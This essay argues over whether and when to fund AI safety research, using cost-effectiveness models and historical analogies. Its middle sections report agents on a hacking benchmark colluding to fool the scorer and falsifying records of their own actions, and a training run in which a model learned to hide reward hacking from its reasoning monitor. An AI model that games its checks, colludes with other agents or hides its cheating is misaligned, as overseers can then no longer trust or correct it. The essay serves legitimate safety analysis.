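Bouchard still supports some funding. In her essay she proposes starting with at most low millions of dollars for academic research into whether AGI would be dangerous at all. The researchers would have relevant credentials and publish in peer-reviewed journals, and they would not need to accept or reject the usual beliefs about AI risk to take part. They would ask which technologies might lead to AGI, whether anyone can predict when it will arrive, and whether its goals would resemble human ones. If they found evidence of danger, funding would rise.

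She compares this to the way scientists gather information about other catastrophes. NASA plans to launch a space telescope, NEO Surveyor, in 2027 to look for dangerous asteroids. Volcanologists want better monitoring, perhaps with a dedicated satellite, and health agencies watch for outbreaks of new viruses.

It is a sensible proposal, and close to what Sunstein's ladder of responses would recommend for weak evidence. The comparison leaves something out, though. NASA also paid for the DART test when it knew of no asteroid on course to hit the Earth. The budget is small too. METR alone could use about $5 million a year for each of its main lines of work, and some of that work investigates whether current systems are dangerous, which is what Bouchard says she wants to know. The quality controls she asks for are a separate matter from the amount, and a funder could adopt them at any budget.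 (She also thinks the same money would achieve far more later, which is an argument about timing.)

### Counting theories

To show how many theories of the mind there might be, Bouchard supposes that 100 bits are enough to state the correct one, and says that this allows 10,000 theories. It actually allows 2^100, or about 10^30. The larger number doesn't strengthen her argument, because the number of theories doesn't determine their probabilities. Describing a thousand more ways in which a mind might work doesn't change the chance that companies will build AGI out of neural networks. Scott Alexander had rejected the same reasoning when it was used in the opposite direction, to argue that extinction is improbable because it is only one of many outcomes.

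A funder needs to know how much of the risk comes from systems the research would apply to. Suppose a $10 million grant removes one part in 100,000 of the risk from systems like today's and none of the risk from other systems. Suppose also, as before, that the total risk is 5 per cent and threatens 8 billion people.

| Share of the risk that comes from systems like today's | Cost per life saved |
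|---|---|
| All of it | $2,500 |
| One half | $5,000 |
| One tenth | $25,000 |
| One thousandth | $2.5 million |

If the share is one half, the grant is as good as the best health charities. If it is one tenth, a philanthropist should prefer the charities, but a government that values a life at $10 million should still fund the grant, and should do so even if the share is one thousandth. So uncertainty about the route to AGI reduces the value of a grant in proportion, and only extreme uncertainty would make it worthless.

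Bouchard has evidence that the share is small. She cites a 2025 survey in which 76 per cent of AI researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. One commenter answered that "unlikely" could still mean a probability above 10 per cent. Bouchard agreed, but pointed out that the survey does not establish that most researchers meant this. The question was also about scaling alone. A system that needs two or three new ideas may still be a neural network trained with reinforcement learning, and much of what researchers learn about present models would then apply to it.

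Her second premise, that a remedy fits only some theories, is true of only some safety research. A tool for reading the internal activity of a neural network would be useless on a program that worked by manipulating symbols. But a rule against holding unneeded passwords restricts any AI agent, however it works.

The forecaster David Mathers, who took her side of the argument seriously and disagreed with much of it, looked up Coefficient Giving's seven most recent grants for AI safety and governance. They paid for:

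- a project by METR and the research institute RAND on testing for risky capabilities;
- training workshops;
- a workshop on governance at a machine-learning conference;
- general support for the Centre for the Governance of AI;
- a University of Maryland study of whether language models hide information in their written reasoning;
- research on misalignment at a laboratory in Cambridge;
- secure computing for evaluations.

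Mathers said he had no idea whether these were good or bad on Bouchard's view. She replied that very little of the funding could be justified as preparation for AGI. Yet only the Maryland study, and perhaps the Cambridge research, clearly depend on how language models work. Workshops and governance may waste money for other reasons, but not because they presuppose the wrong theory of intelligence.

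### Mathers's dilemma

When Bouchard said that funders should do science instead, Mathers asked how that would help. If current models are similar enough to a future AGI, experiments on them are useful preparation, and many of the grants she criticises pay for such experiments. If current models are too different from any possible AGI to teach us about it, he could not see how more science would prepare us either.

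Bouchard answered that thirty years ago, much of AI research was about symbolic systems, which follow explicit rules. She doubts that spending a hundred or a thousand times as much on those systems would have taught anyone much about AGI. She thinks research on language models may turn out the same way, but that more fundamental research into how to build capable AI would help.

This answer is consistent but awkward for a safety funder, because research that discovers how to build AGI also makes it possible to build it. If the funder's worry is justified, paying for that research would bring the danger closer, and companies that expect to profit from it already fund a great deal of it. The dilemma also applies to Bouchard's own proposal. She admits that it is difficult to say whether an AGI would be dangerous without specific knowledge of how it will be built, so her academics would have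 the same trouble as everyone else. They could criticise existing arguments, which is cheap and worth doing, and examine existing models, which many safety researchers already do.

Mathers also thought Bouchard was moving between saying that nobody can know when AGI will arrive and saying that it is far away. She put the probability of AGI within ten years at well under 0.05 per cent, but also said that such guesses, including her own, have very little value. He argued that if technology is as hard to predict as she says, nobody should be so confident that AGI won't come soon.

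That number matters more to the question than the argument about theories. Spending $10 billion on AI safety passes the government's test if it lowers the decade's risk of catastrophe by one in 50,000. If the risk were 0.05 per cent, the spending would have to remove 4 per cent of it. If only one AGI in ten led to a catastrophe, the risk would be a tenth as large and the spending would have to remove 40 per cent of it. The best health charities would save about 2 million lives with $10 billion, so to match them the spending would have to remove half of the 0.05 per cent risk, even if AGI were certain to kill all 8 billion people. Someone who believed Bouchard's estimate would have little reason to donate to AI safety even if the correct theory of intelligence were known.

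### The evidence that would change her mind

In December 2025, Bouchard listed six kinds of evidence that would do much to convince her she was wrong about near-term AGI, and gave each a weight out of five. This was fair of her, and few people on either side have done the same.

| Evidence | Weight | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable uses of AI that justify the investment in it | 3 | Large sales, but unclear profits for the customers |
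| Progress on fundamental problems such as planning, continual learning and reliability | 5 | Partial |
| Self-driving cars with no human in the loop | 4 | Not met while remote staff still help the cars |
| Profitable and impressive new uses of humanoid robots | 4 | Trials |
| AI that comes up with new, correct ideas by itself | 5 | Met in mathematics and theoretical computer science |
| An AI that learns the video game StarCraft II without first imitating people, from no more practice than DeepMind's AlphaStar had | 3 | No known example |

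Bouchard said that by profits she meant those of businesses that use AI, since the companies that sell it can profit even if their customers don't. Todd counts $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026. Their customers presumably expect something for that money, but AI has had no large effect on GDP so far. Humanoid robots are at an earlier stage. Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (November 2026) that one had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success, as a proof of concept.

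The greatest change is in mathematics. Mathers had asked whether a score of 40 per cent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would suggest that AI might soon do original research. The best model then scored 18 per cent. Bouchard thought it would not, saying that language models had done well on written tests for years without, as far as she knew, producing a notable new idea. Mathers guessed that AI would make its first real contributions to mathematics in six to nine years.

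It took less than one. OpenAI published its AI's solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026. Bouchard had specified that the AI should perform the creative act itself, not just help a researcher search the literature, and some of the new results closely fit that description. In November, Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song published a fast algorithm for finding the cheapest way to connect a network, a problem that had been open for decades. Computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI".

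Bouchard answered this objection in advance. She wrote that if AI became very good at mathematics, that might be a breakthrough like AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, which transformed one field and did not change others. She would be more impressed by an AI that behaved like a playful toddler or a cat. Her reply has some merit, because a computer can check a proof, which makes mathematics unusually easy to train on, and success there doesn't guarantee success in medicine or psychology. But she also inferred that good scores on difficult problems would not carry over to research, and she was wrong about that in the one field where Mathers pressed her on it.

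The item on fundamental problems is harder to judge. Some evidence comes from the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face in July 2026. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that one agent handed out hundreds of assignments and that the agents that took them often passed parts on to others. This is planning at several levels, which is on Bouchard's list. The investigators also used AI agents to analyse the records, and found that these agents were often unreliable and made errors that a careful human researcher would mostly have avoided. So reliability, also on the list, remains a problem.

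So one of the two items she weighted most heavily has arrived in at least one field, as has part of the other. Bouchard does not seem to have changed her mind, judging by the title of an October 2026 post, *The sloppy research fuelling fears of superhuman AI*. She may still be right that AGI is more than ten years away, but a probability below 1 in 2,000 is now very hard to defend.

### What the attack on Hugging Face made it possible to measure

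Bouchard also complained that little safety research is both scientifically defensible and about AGI. The investigation of the attack is clearly about existing systems. Whether this is a weakness depends on whether existing systems can already do some of what people fear from later ones.

OpenAI had set tens of thousands of agents to work on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking tasks. In each task, an agent had to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret string as proof. An estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs could not be broken into through the specified flaw. Agents with impossible tasks began looking for ways to cheat, and discovered that they could leave messages for one another in a shared storage system.

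Wijk and colleagues, two researchers from METR and one from the safety organisation Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI reconstructing what followed. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Some gave up their own chance of passing to run experiments that would help the rest. About 700 joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their written reasoning showed that they knew the attack was outside their task and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the other agents, as they were generally inclined to do.

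The investigators measured behaviour that people had previously argued about in the abstract. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board during the main part of the attack took part in it. At least a fifth of the agents in the data showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7 per cent did so, in small tests that were easy to spot. The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing, well within the budget Bouchard would allow, but it also needed access that only OpenAI could give.

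So researchers can now study some of the hazard directly, and identify remedies for it, without a theory of AGI. Better isolation between agents and tighter control of passwords would have hindered this attack, and would also hinder a similar one by a system that worked on quite different principles.

A single incident provides limited evidence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and nothing in the investigation indicates that they had a larger aim. Wijk and colleagues did not examine whether the agents would have caused more serious harm in other circumstances, or how training had produced the behaviour. They relied largely on their own AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents ran on one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out having been misled by them. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, calls the attack a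 major warning shot in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, which the evidence supports much better than her suggestion that it might be the last one we get.

Finding the cause of such behaviour would be more useful than describing it again. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists questions METR would like investigators to ask, including whether they can trace the behaviour to particular training runs and whether a developer's fixes would address the cause. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) may lead to a method for tracing it. The paper introduces a formal framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait, such as a tendency to cheat, more or less common. Although the framework is a theory of how traits spread during training rather than of catastrophe, it is quantitative and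 has been tested on several models.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Researchers may be catching less cheating because the models cheat less or because they hide it better.

### When a remedy hides the fault

Google has measured a case in which training made a model better at hiding its cheating. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task properly, to the model's written reasoning as well as its answers. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's full safety report. The run was small and produced no model that Google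 released.

During training, the model used the words for discussing such shortcuts 61 per cent less often. Someone who monitored only its reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. But signs of shortcuts in its answers rose by 26 per cent, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. If those signs accurately reflect the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 at the start of training there were 126 at the end. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80.

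This result supports Bouchard's claim that an attempt to reduce the risk might increase it. It also weakens her conclusion, because Google learned the direction of the effect by comparing two training runs, without a theory of intelligence. In a comparable run where the penalty did not depend on the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as often as before, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. Google now cites the result as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

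Other harmful effects would not appear in any training run. Suppose a system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if a company releases it, but its obvious faults mean there is only a one in three chance that the company will. The total risk is 3.3 per cent. Safety researchers then remove the obvious faults and halve the chance that the system causes a catastrophe once released, so the company is certain to release it. The total risk rises to 5 per cent, although the research did what the researchers intended. If the company would have released the faulty system anyway, the same research cuts the risk from 10 to 5 per cent. Whether the research raises or lowers the risk depends on what the company would have done without it, and researchers can't learn that by studying the model.

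### Cluelessness

Philosophers call the general form of this problem cluelessness. In her 2016 paper *Cluelessness*, the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes a simple version from a complex one. Helping a stranger across the road is an example of the simple version. It delays traffic by a few seconds, which may change when a couple conceives and therefore which child is born, and a distant descendant of that child may be a tyrant or a great doctor. These long-run effects could be much larger than the benefit to the stranger. But there is no more reason to expect a tyrant if one helps than if one does not, so the possibilities cancel out and one should still help.

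In the complex version, people have specific reasons to expect large good effects and other specific reasons to expect large bad ones. These reasons differ in kind, so they don't cancel out, and there is no clear way to weigh them against each other. AI safety research fits this description fairly well, since it may produce methods that prevent a catastrophe but may also make dangerous systems easier to sell. An imprecise probability that allows for both outcomes cannot justify the grant.

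However, complex cluelessness does not support funding anything else either. Greaves's own examples include charities that save lives in poor countries. Preventing deaths changes the size of later populations, and there are serious arguments both that this is good and that it is bad. Bouchard's fundamental research would have the same problem. A donor who took complex cluelessness to rule out AI safety grants would also have to rule out mosquito nets.

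Trials have shown that mosquito nets prevent malaria, and the doubts about them concern later effects, but some AI safety research may not achieve even its immediate aim. That is a good reason to prefer projects whose immediate effect somebody can test, as Google did with its penalty.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

The best-known example of safety research with mixed effects is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give answers like the ones those people prefer. Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published an early version in 2017, partly as a step towards aligning advanced AI. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. The method then helped make ChatGPT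 a success. Christiano has since argued that the work was good on balance, partly because companies would soon have found something similar. He may be right, but then safety funders can also claim less credit for the benefits.

Grants to organisations can go wrong in the same way. In 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI, then a nonprofit, which became one of the companies racing to build AGI. Some donors have paid for lobbying to pause AI development. A commenter in Bouchard's discussion observed that these two kinds of donation can hardly both have been good ideas, and that both may have been mistakes.

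It can also be hard to tell whether a result is about safety or about capability. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues combined dozens of language models' scores on standard tests of ability into a single measure of general capability, then compared it with the models' scores on safety tests. Several safety tests correlated very strongly with capability. The correlation was about 0.8 for TruthfulQA, which is supposed to measure whether a model avoids repeating common falsehoods. A company could therefore report progress on safety when it had only built a more capable model. Other safety tests showed little connection with capability, and on one test of hazardous knowledge the more capable models did worse. Ren and colleagues recommend that safety researchers concentrate on properties that don't improve automatically as models become more capable.

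These correlations show that a funder who pays for higher scores on the wrong test may be funding capability, and that checking for this before making a grant is fairly easy. They don't show that safety research speeds up AI.

A small acceleration of dangerous AI could cancel the benefit of a safety grant. At the rate expected for 2026, philanthropists pay for the equivalent of 180 grants of $10 million a year. If these are equally good, each adds about two days of philanthropically funded work. A grant that brings dangerous AI forward by more than two days therefore takes away more working time than it adds. The real limit is below two days because company and government safety teams would lose that time too.

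Bringing AI forward by two days would be a large effect for a $10 million safety grant. If companies spend $400 billion a year on building AI, they spend $10 million every 13 minutes, so the grant would have to be more than 200 times as effective at speeding up progress as the industry's own spending. Early research on human feedback may well have been that effective, but a study of how agents cheat on a hacking test probably isn't.

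## Whether to spend now or wait for better understanding

Bouchard argues that nobody can aim safety money without a theory of AGI, and that the same money would do far more good later, when people know how an AGI will work. In *Shouldn't we spend money on AGI safety, just in case?* she imagines people in the 1890s who correctly fear that someone will one day build bombs able to destroy cities, and that one might go off by accident. They don't know whether such a bomb would use gravity, ice or energy from other dimensions, so they can do almost nothing about accidents. By the late 1930s and the 1940s, she writes, people were probably millions of times better able to reduce this danger. She thinks the same could be true of AGI if it is decades away.

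The history of the atomic bomb gives some support to waiting for better understanding. In August 1945 Captain William Parsons, the weapons officer on the Hiroshima mission, worried that the plane might crash on take-off and set off the bomb. The bomb used cordite, an explosive, to fire one piece of uranium at another, so Parsons left the cordite out until the plane was in the air. The precaution cost almost nothing, but nobody could have thought of it without knowing how the bomb worked.

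The physicist Leó Szilárd tried to act earlier. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on AI risk, which summarised her study in *New report* (2015). In 1934, 11 years before the first nuclear weapon, Szilárd secretly patented the nuclear chain reaction. He may have wanted to keep the idea secret or to bring it to the military's attention, but the patent did neither. He later had more success persuading other physicists to withhold sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie refused to suppress a paper on the neutrons that fission releases. That paper led several governments to start weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilárd probably slowed the German project in expectation, though it was far behind the American one for other reasons.

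As Bouchard would expect, Szilárd achieved nothing with his patent, which came before the discovery of fission in December 1938, and a little with his campaign for secrecy, which came mostly afterwards. But the first nuclear test took place less than seven years after the discovery, so a funder who had waited for the science to become clear would have had only that long to notice, find people and get results.

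The example also assumes that AI research today is at the stage physics had reached in the 1890s. Nobody was trying to build a nuclear weapon then, whereas several companies are now trying to build AGI and have working systems that anyone can study, so 1939 is at least as natural a comparison. Ord (2022) warns against using the history of the bomb as a map for other technologies at all, and compares it instead to another traveller's account of a nearby land.

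### A formula for waiting

Suppose a dollar does k times as much good later as it does now, and p is the chance that later is too late, either because the catastrophe has happened or because nobody can still prevent it. A dollar spent now does 1 unit of good, and a dollar kept for later does k(1 − p) units on average. Waiting therefore wins when

k(1 − p) > 1

When p is one half, a dollar kept for later does 5 units of good if k is 10, so waiting is much better. If k is 1.5, it does 0.75 units, and the funder should spend now. If k is a million, as Bouchard suggests it might be, it does 500,000 units.

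| k | Waiting wins if the chance of being too late is below |
|---|---|
| 1.5 | 33% |
| 2 | 50% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 100 | 99% |
| 1,000,000 | 99.9999% |

If k, the value of a later grant divided by the value of the same grant today, is a million, then it hardly matters when AGI will arrive. Bouchard gets such a large number because people in the 1890s could do almost nothing, and dividing by almost nothing gives an enormous ratio. AI safety researchers today can do more. If there is even a 1 in 1,000 chance that a grant made today will be as useful as the same grant made in twenty years, today's grant is worth at least a thousandth of the later one on average, so k is at most 1,000. (This ignores the possibility that today's grant does harm.) To defend a k of a million, Bouchard would have to be almost certain that nothing people learn from present systems will apply to an AGI. Researchers'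 doubts that scaling alone will lead to AGI do not justify anything close to that certainty.

Ord gives a more cautious estimate in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). The further away a danger is, the harder it is to see clearly, a problem he calls nearsightedness. Someone who works on a specific remedy decades ahead may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with something that later tools will make easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research at that time was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, which would make k at least 10.

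When Ord wrote, the median expert in one survey gave a 50 per cent chance of human-level AI by 2040. If the value of research rises tenfold over 25 years at a steady rate, it rises by about 10 per cent a year. Waiting another year is then worthwhile only if the chance that the delay will make the money useless is below about 9 per cent. Even Bouchard's millionfold increase, spread over the fifty years from the 1890s to the 1940s, is 32 per cent a year, which raises the limit to 24 per cent.

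Knowledge doesn't grow at a steady rate, and most of what Parsons needed to know was discovered after 1938. But part of the increase Ord expected has already happened. Researchers in 2014 had nothing like today's models to experiment on, so k should be smaller for waiting from 2026 than it was for waiting from 2014.

### Why some money should go early even if waiting wins

The formula treats every dollar alike, so it always recommends spending either everything now or nothing. In practice, the best few projects in any period do more good than the hundredth. Suppose that in each period four times as much money achieves twice as much, and that k compares equal sums spent now and later. The best share to spend now is then

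1 / (1 + k²(1 − p)²)

With $10 billion to spend and p at one half, a funder should spend $6.4 billion now if k is 1.5. If k is 10, waiting looks five times better, but the funder should still spend about $385 million now. If k is a million, the amount to spend now falls to four cents.

Bouchard would spend up to the low millions now. On these assumptions, spending $3 million out of $10 billion is best if k(1 − p) is about 58, so her budget implies a much smaller multiplier than she suggests. She could answer that this money is for finding out whether the danger is real, which would help direct any later spending.

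That answer is reasonable, but it means that k depends partly on what researchers do in the meantime. Suppose a tenth of the money is enough for them to prepare, and that k will be 10 if they have prepared and 2 if they haven't. If p is one half, keeping all the money for later does 2 × 0.5, or 1 unit of good per dollar, the same as spending it all now. Spending a tenth now and the rest later does 0.1 + 0.9 × 10 × 0.5, or 4.6 units per dollar.

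Much of what Bouchard is waiting for will arrive whatever safety funders do, because companies will find out how to build AGI in the course of trying to build it. But that knowledge doesn't by itself produce people who can use it to make the system safe. Ord lists several kinds of early work that make later work more valuable:

- finding out whether the whole effort is going in the wrong direction;
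- training people and improving organisations;
- attracting more people and money, where an hour's work might eventually bring in a hundred hours;
- starting research that has to go through many stages, as builders have to finish one storey of a skyscraper before the next.

He was least sure about the last of these, since examples from business suggested a lead time of only a couple of years. He also warned that a movement that grows too fast may collapse or lose its values. In 2014 he advised putting more effort into these preparations over the following decade and concentrating on specific research later. That decade is over, so even on his own timetable the case for delaying specific research is weaker now.

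*The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* (Cook and Corlouer, 2022) combines several of these considerations in one model. A single funder divides capital each year between research, influence over AI developers and savings, and tries to maximise the chance that AGI goes well. Returns diminish, old research can lose its relevance, and influence becomes more expensive as others compete for it. The paper concludes that funders should spend at least 5 per cent of their capital a year, and in some cases 35 per cent. At the time, they were spending at most 3 per cent.

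The highest annual spending rate is for a median AGI date of 2030 and a hard alignment problem. If the problem is easy, the rate for 2030 falls to about 25 per cent. With a median date of 2050, the funder should spend about 15 per cent a year if the problem is easy but only 5 or 6 per cent if it is hard. A hard problem is therefore a reason to spend quickly when little time is left, but with more time it can be a reason to save until there is enough money to make a difference.

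These rates depend on guesses about how fast returns diminish, but the best schedule typically does only 5 to 15 per cent better than spending each year whatever the capital earns. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Giving Now vs. Later?* presents an earlier model, in which the best policy is to spend nothing while AGI is very unlikely in the current decade, then about 3 per cent of capital a year once the median estimate of its arrival is within a few decades. The two models give different rates, but neither favours waiting for someone who thinks AGI is likely within twenty years.

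Savings can also be lost. In work published on 24 October 2022, Cook and Corlouer named the FTX Foundation as one of the philanthropic funders with a crucial role in reducing AI risk. On 11 November, the cryptocurrency exchange behind the foundation filed for bankruptcy, and the foundation lost whatever it had planned to spend later. A similar loss is quite possible for philanthropists whose wealth is in shares of AI companies, though those shares might also be worth far more if AGI arrives.

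### Preparing for the danger to come early

Nobody knows when the danger will arrive, and the value of spending now depends on when it does. *Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) points out that many people will be able to work on a danger that comes in fifty years, but only people working now can do anything about one that comes in five. If returns diminish, each piece of work matters more when the danger comes early, because less work will have been done in total.

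He compares work aimed at AI arriving soon (S), within 20 years of 2015, with work aimed at AI arriving later (L), 20 to 70 years after 2015. As in the model for problems of unknown difficulty, the value of an extra unit of work is inversely proportional to the total work done. The value of a little extra work on the early case, relative to the later one, is then

p(S)/p(L) × n(S)/n(L) × r(L)/r(S)

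Here p is the probability of each case, n is how relevant work done today would be, and r is the total work that each case will receive before the solution is needed. Cotton-Barratt asked researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute to estimate the ratios between the two cases, and the medians were 0.22 for p, 1.5 for n and 10 for r. Their product is 3.3, so by these estimates work on the early case was about three times as valuable as work on the later one, even though AI was less than a quarter as likely to come soon as later.

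A second model reverses the result. If each piece of work attracts more work in proportion, an early start keeps its advantage however long the problem lasts. The comparison then depends on how much work people have already done on each case. The median estimate was that they had done three times as much on the later one. Work on the earlier case is therefore worth 0.22 × 3 = 0.66 times as much as work on the later case, which makes the later work about 1.5 times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt chose the two models to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. The estimates also varied widely, and using the lowest or highest answer to every question gives results from 0.12 to 153 in the first model.

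His dividing line, 2035, is now nine years away. With his other medians unchanged, the second model also favours the early case if AI that arrives by 2085 has at least a one in four chance of arriving by 2035. However, the other medians have probably changed too. Most safety researchers now study the kind of system that would matter if AGI came soon, and each additional researcher adds less as their number grows.

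Cotton-Barratt's argument also corrects the simple formula for waiting, which assumes that a dollar spent now does equal good whether the danger comes early or late. Suppose it does m times as much good if the danger comes early, and k compares later spending with present spending in the case where the danger comes late. Waiting then wins when

k > 1 + m × p/(1 − p)

His colleagues' medians imply that m is 1.5 × 10, or 15. With the 2015 odds of 0.22, k must exceed 4.3 to justify waiting, and Ord's figure of 10 still does. If the danger is as likely to come early as late, k must exceed 16, so 10 is too low. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, Ord agreed that work aimed at early AGI has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but he wants a balanced portfolio rather than a bet on one date.

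### Option value

Economists have studied the choice between acting and waiting since the 1970s, mostly for environmental decisions. They use the term quasi-option value, which OECD's *Quasi-option value* defines as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. For example, a government that leaves a forest standing can still clear it next year if it turns out to contain nothing special, but clearing it now can't be undone.

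Suppose a funder can spend $100 million on a remedy that works only on systems built like today's. There is an even chance that dangerous systems will be of this kind, in which case the remedy is worth $300 million, and nothing otherwise. Spending now gains $50 million on average. A funder who can wait to see what the dangerous systems are like pays only if the remedy will work, and so gains half of $200 million, or $100 million, on average. The extra $50 million is the quasi-option value of waiting. If there is also a chance p that the remedy then comes too late, waiting gains only $100 million × (1 − p) on average, which is more than spending now gains only if p is below one half.

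The case for waiting assumes that the information arrives by itself. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, call this independent learning and contrast it with dependent learning, where people find out only by acting. In their example, an oil company has to drill exploratory wells off the coast of California to learn whether there is enough oil to sell. If learning is dependent, the case for some early action is stronger, and the best amount of action depends on how much is needed to get the answer.

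AI safety involves both kinds of learning. A funder can learn what kind of systems companies will build by watching them, but will not learn whether a safety method works unless somebody tries it. Suppose that, in the example, only a trial can show whether the remedy fits, and a $5 million pilot would settle the question. Paying for the pilot first then gains $95 million on average, which is almost as good as waiting for free information and much better than waiting for information that never comes. The OECD chapter notes that delay gains nothing if the ignorance cannot be resolved.

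Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, shows that irreversibility can be a reason either to wait or to act. A power company that installs expensive filters can't get its money back if the pollution turns out to be harmless, which favours waiting. But the pollution may do permanent damage, which favours acting now. In his simplest model, the harm from pollution varies unpredictably from year to year. With no overall trend, a discount rate of 4 per cent and a volatility of 20 per cent a year, a government should wait to adopt a policy until its expected benefits are twice its costs, not just equal to them. With half the volatility, benefits of 1.4 times the costs are enough.

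A funder who renews a safety programme every year commits very little money irreversibly, whereas extinction is permanent. This favours spending now, but greater uncertainty does not always justify more precaution. Gollier and Treich conclude that the intuition "more uncertainty, more flexibility" has a weak economic basis, because uncertainty also has other effects. For instance, people who face a more uncertain future may want to pass on more wealth to it, and spending on precautions now leaves less to pass on.

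### Scurvy

Bouchard's example concerns a danger that nobody could yet observe. In other cases, people reduced a danger long before they had a correct theory of it. One of the best known is scurvy, which killed more sailors on long voyages than battle did.

On 20 May 1747 James Lind, surgeon of the British warship *Salisbury*, chose twelve sailors with scurvy whose cases were as alike as he could find, and gave them all the same basic diet. He divided them into six pairs and gave each pair a different daily treatment: cider, dilute sulphuric acid, vinegar, sea water, a paste containing garlic and mustard seed, or two oranges and a lemon. The fruit ran out after six days. By then one of the men who had eaten it was fit for duty, and the other was well enough to nurse the rest. The pair on cider improved a little.

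Lind's theory was wrong. He believed that damp air caused scurvy by blocking perspiration, and in his 1753 treatise he recommended a syrup made by heating citrus juice, which destroys much of its vitamin C. The navy didn't adopt lemon juice as a general measure until 1795, 48 years after his trial. Scurvy then almost disappeared from its ships, although no one knew why the juice worked.

Many doctors thought the acid in lemons prevented scurvy. In the 1860s the navy replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, which are at least as acidic but only about a quarter as effective against scurvy, and preparation and storage destroyed much of that effect. In 1875 and 1876 scurvy disabled many of the men on a British Arctic expedition. Some doctors then decided that the disease came from poisons in badly preserved meat. Robert Falcon Scott's men got scurvy in the Antarctic in 1902 even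 though their doctors inspected the tinned food before serving it. Researchers began to recover the right explanation in 1907, when Axel Holst and Theodor Frølich produced scurvy in guinea pigs, which let them test one food after another. Chemists identified vitamin C in 1932.

The hazard therefore existed before the research began, and doctors could observe it again on every long voyage. A small trial was enough to find the remedy, but wrong theories delayed its use and later led people to replace it with something much worse.

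### Cholera and London's sewers

Cholera reached London in 1832, and most doctors and officials blamed miasma, the bad air from rotting matter. Edwin Chadwick, the leading sanitary reformer, told a parliamentary committee in 1846 that all smell is disease. During the 1848–49 epidemic, the sewer authorities acted on this belief by removing cesspools and flushing the sewers into the Thames, from which many Londoners drank. About 14,000 people in the city died of cholera, and the flushing probably added to the number.

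The physician John Snow argued that people caught cholera by swallowing something in contaminated water. In 1854 he compared south London households, often on the same street, that got their water from two different companies. One company still drew its water from the Thames in the city, while the other had moved its intake upstream, above the sewage. In the first seven weeks of that year's epidemic, cholera killed 315 people per 10,000 houses supplied by the first company and 37 per 10,000 supplied by the second. Snow couldn't identify what was in the water, and most officials remained unconvinced.

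In the hot summer of 1858 the Thames smelled so bad that members of Parliament could hardly bear to work beside it, and within weeks they voted to pay for new sewers. The engineer Joseph Bazalgette built 82 miles of large sewers to carry the sewage far downstream. Parliament mainly wanted to get rid of the smell, but the sewers also kept excrement out of the drinking water. London's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, killed more than 5,000 people, mostly in the East End, where Bazalgette's system was unfinished and a water company had supplied unfiltered water.

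People could observe cholera too, and its repeated epidemics allowed Snow to compare households that differed in little except their water supply. The same wrong theory, that bad smells caused disease, first did harm and then a great deal of good. In the 1840s officials who wanted to remove the smell from houses moved the sewage into the water supply, and in the 1860s Bazalgette moved it away from both. The theory gave no reason to care where the sewage went as long as nobody could smell it, so the good result owed a lot to luck. This is a warning to safety funders against counting a plausible purpose as evidence that a remedy works.

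### Steam boilers

A government count found more than 200 steamboat boiler explosions in the United States from 1816 to 1848, with about 2,500 deaths. In 1830 the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society that promoted science and engineering, set up a committee to investigate the explosions, and the Treasury paid for its experiments. Historians often call this the federal government's first grant for experimental research. At the time, thermodynamics, the theory of heat and work, was not yet settled. Many scientists still thought of heat as a weightless fluid, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson formulated the modern laws only around 1850.

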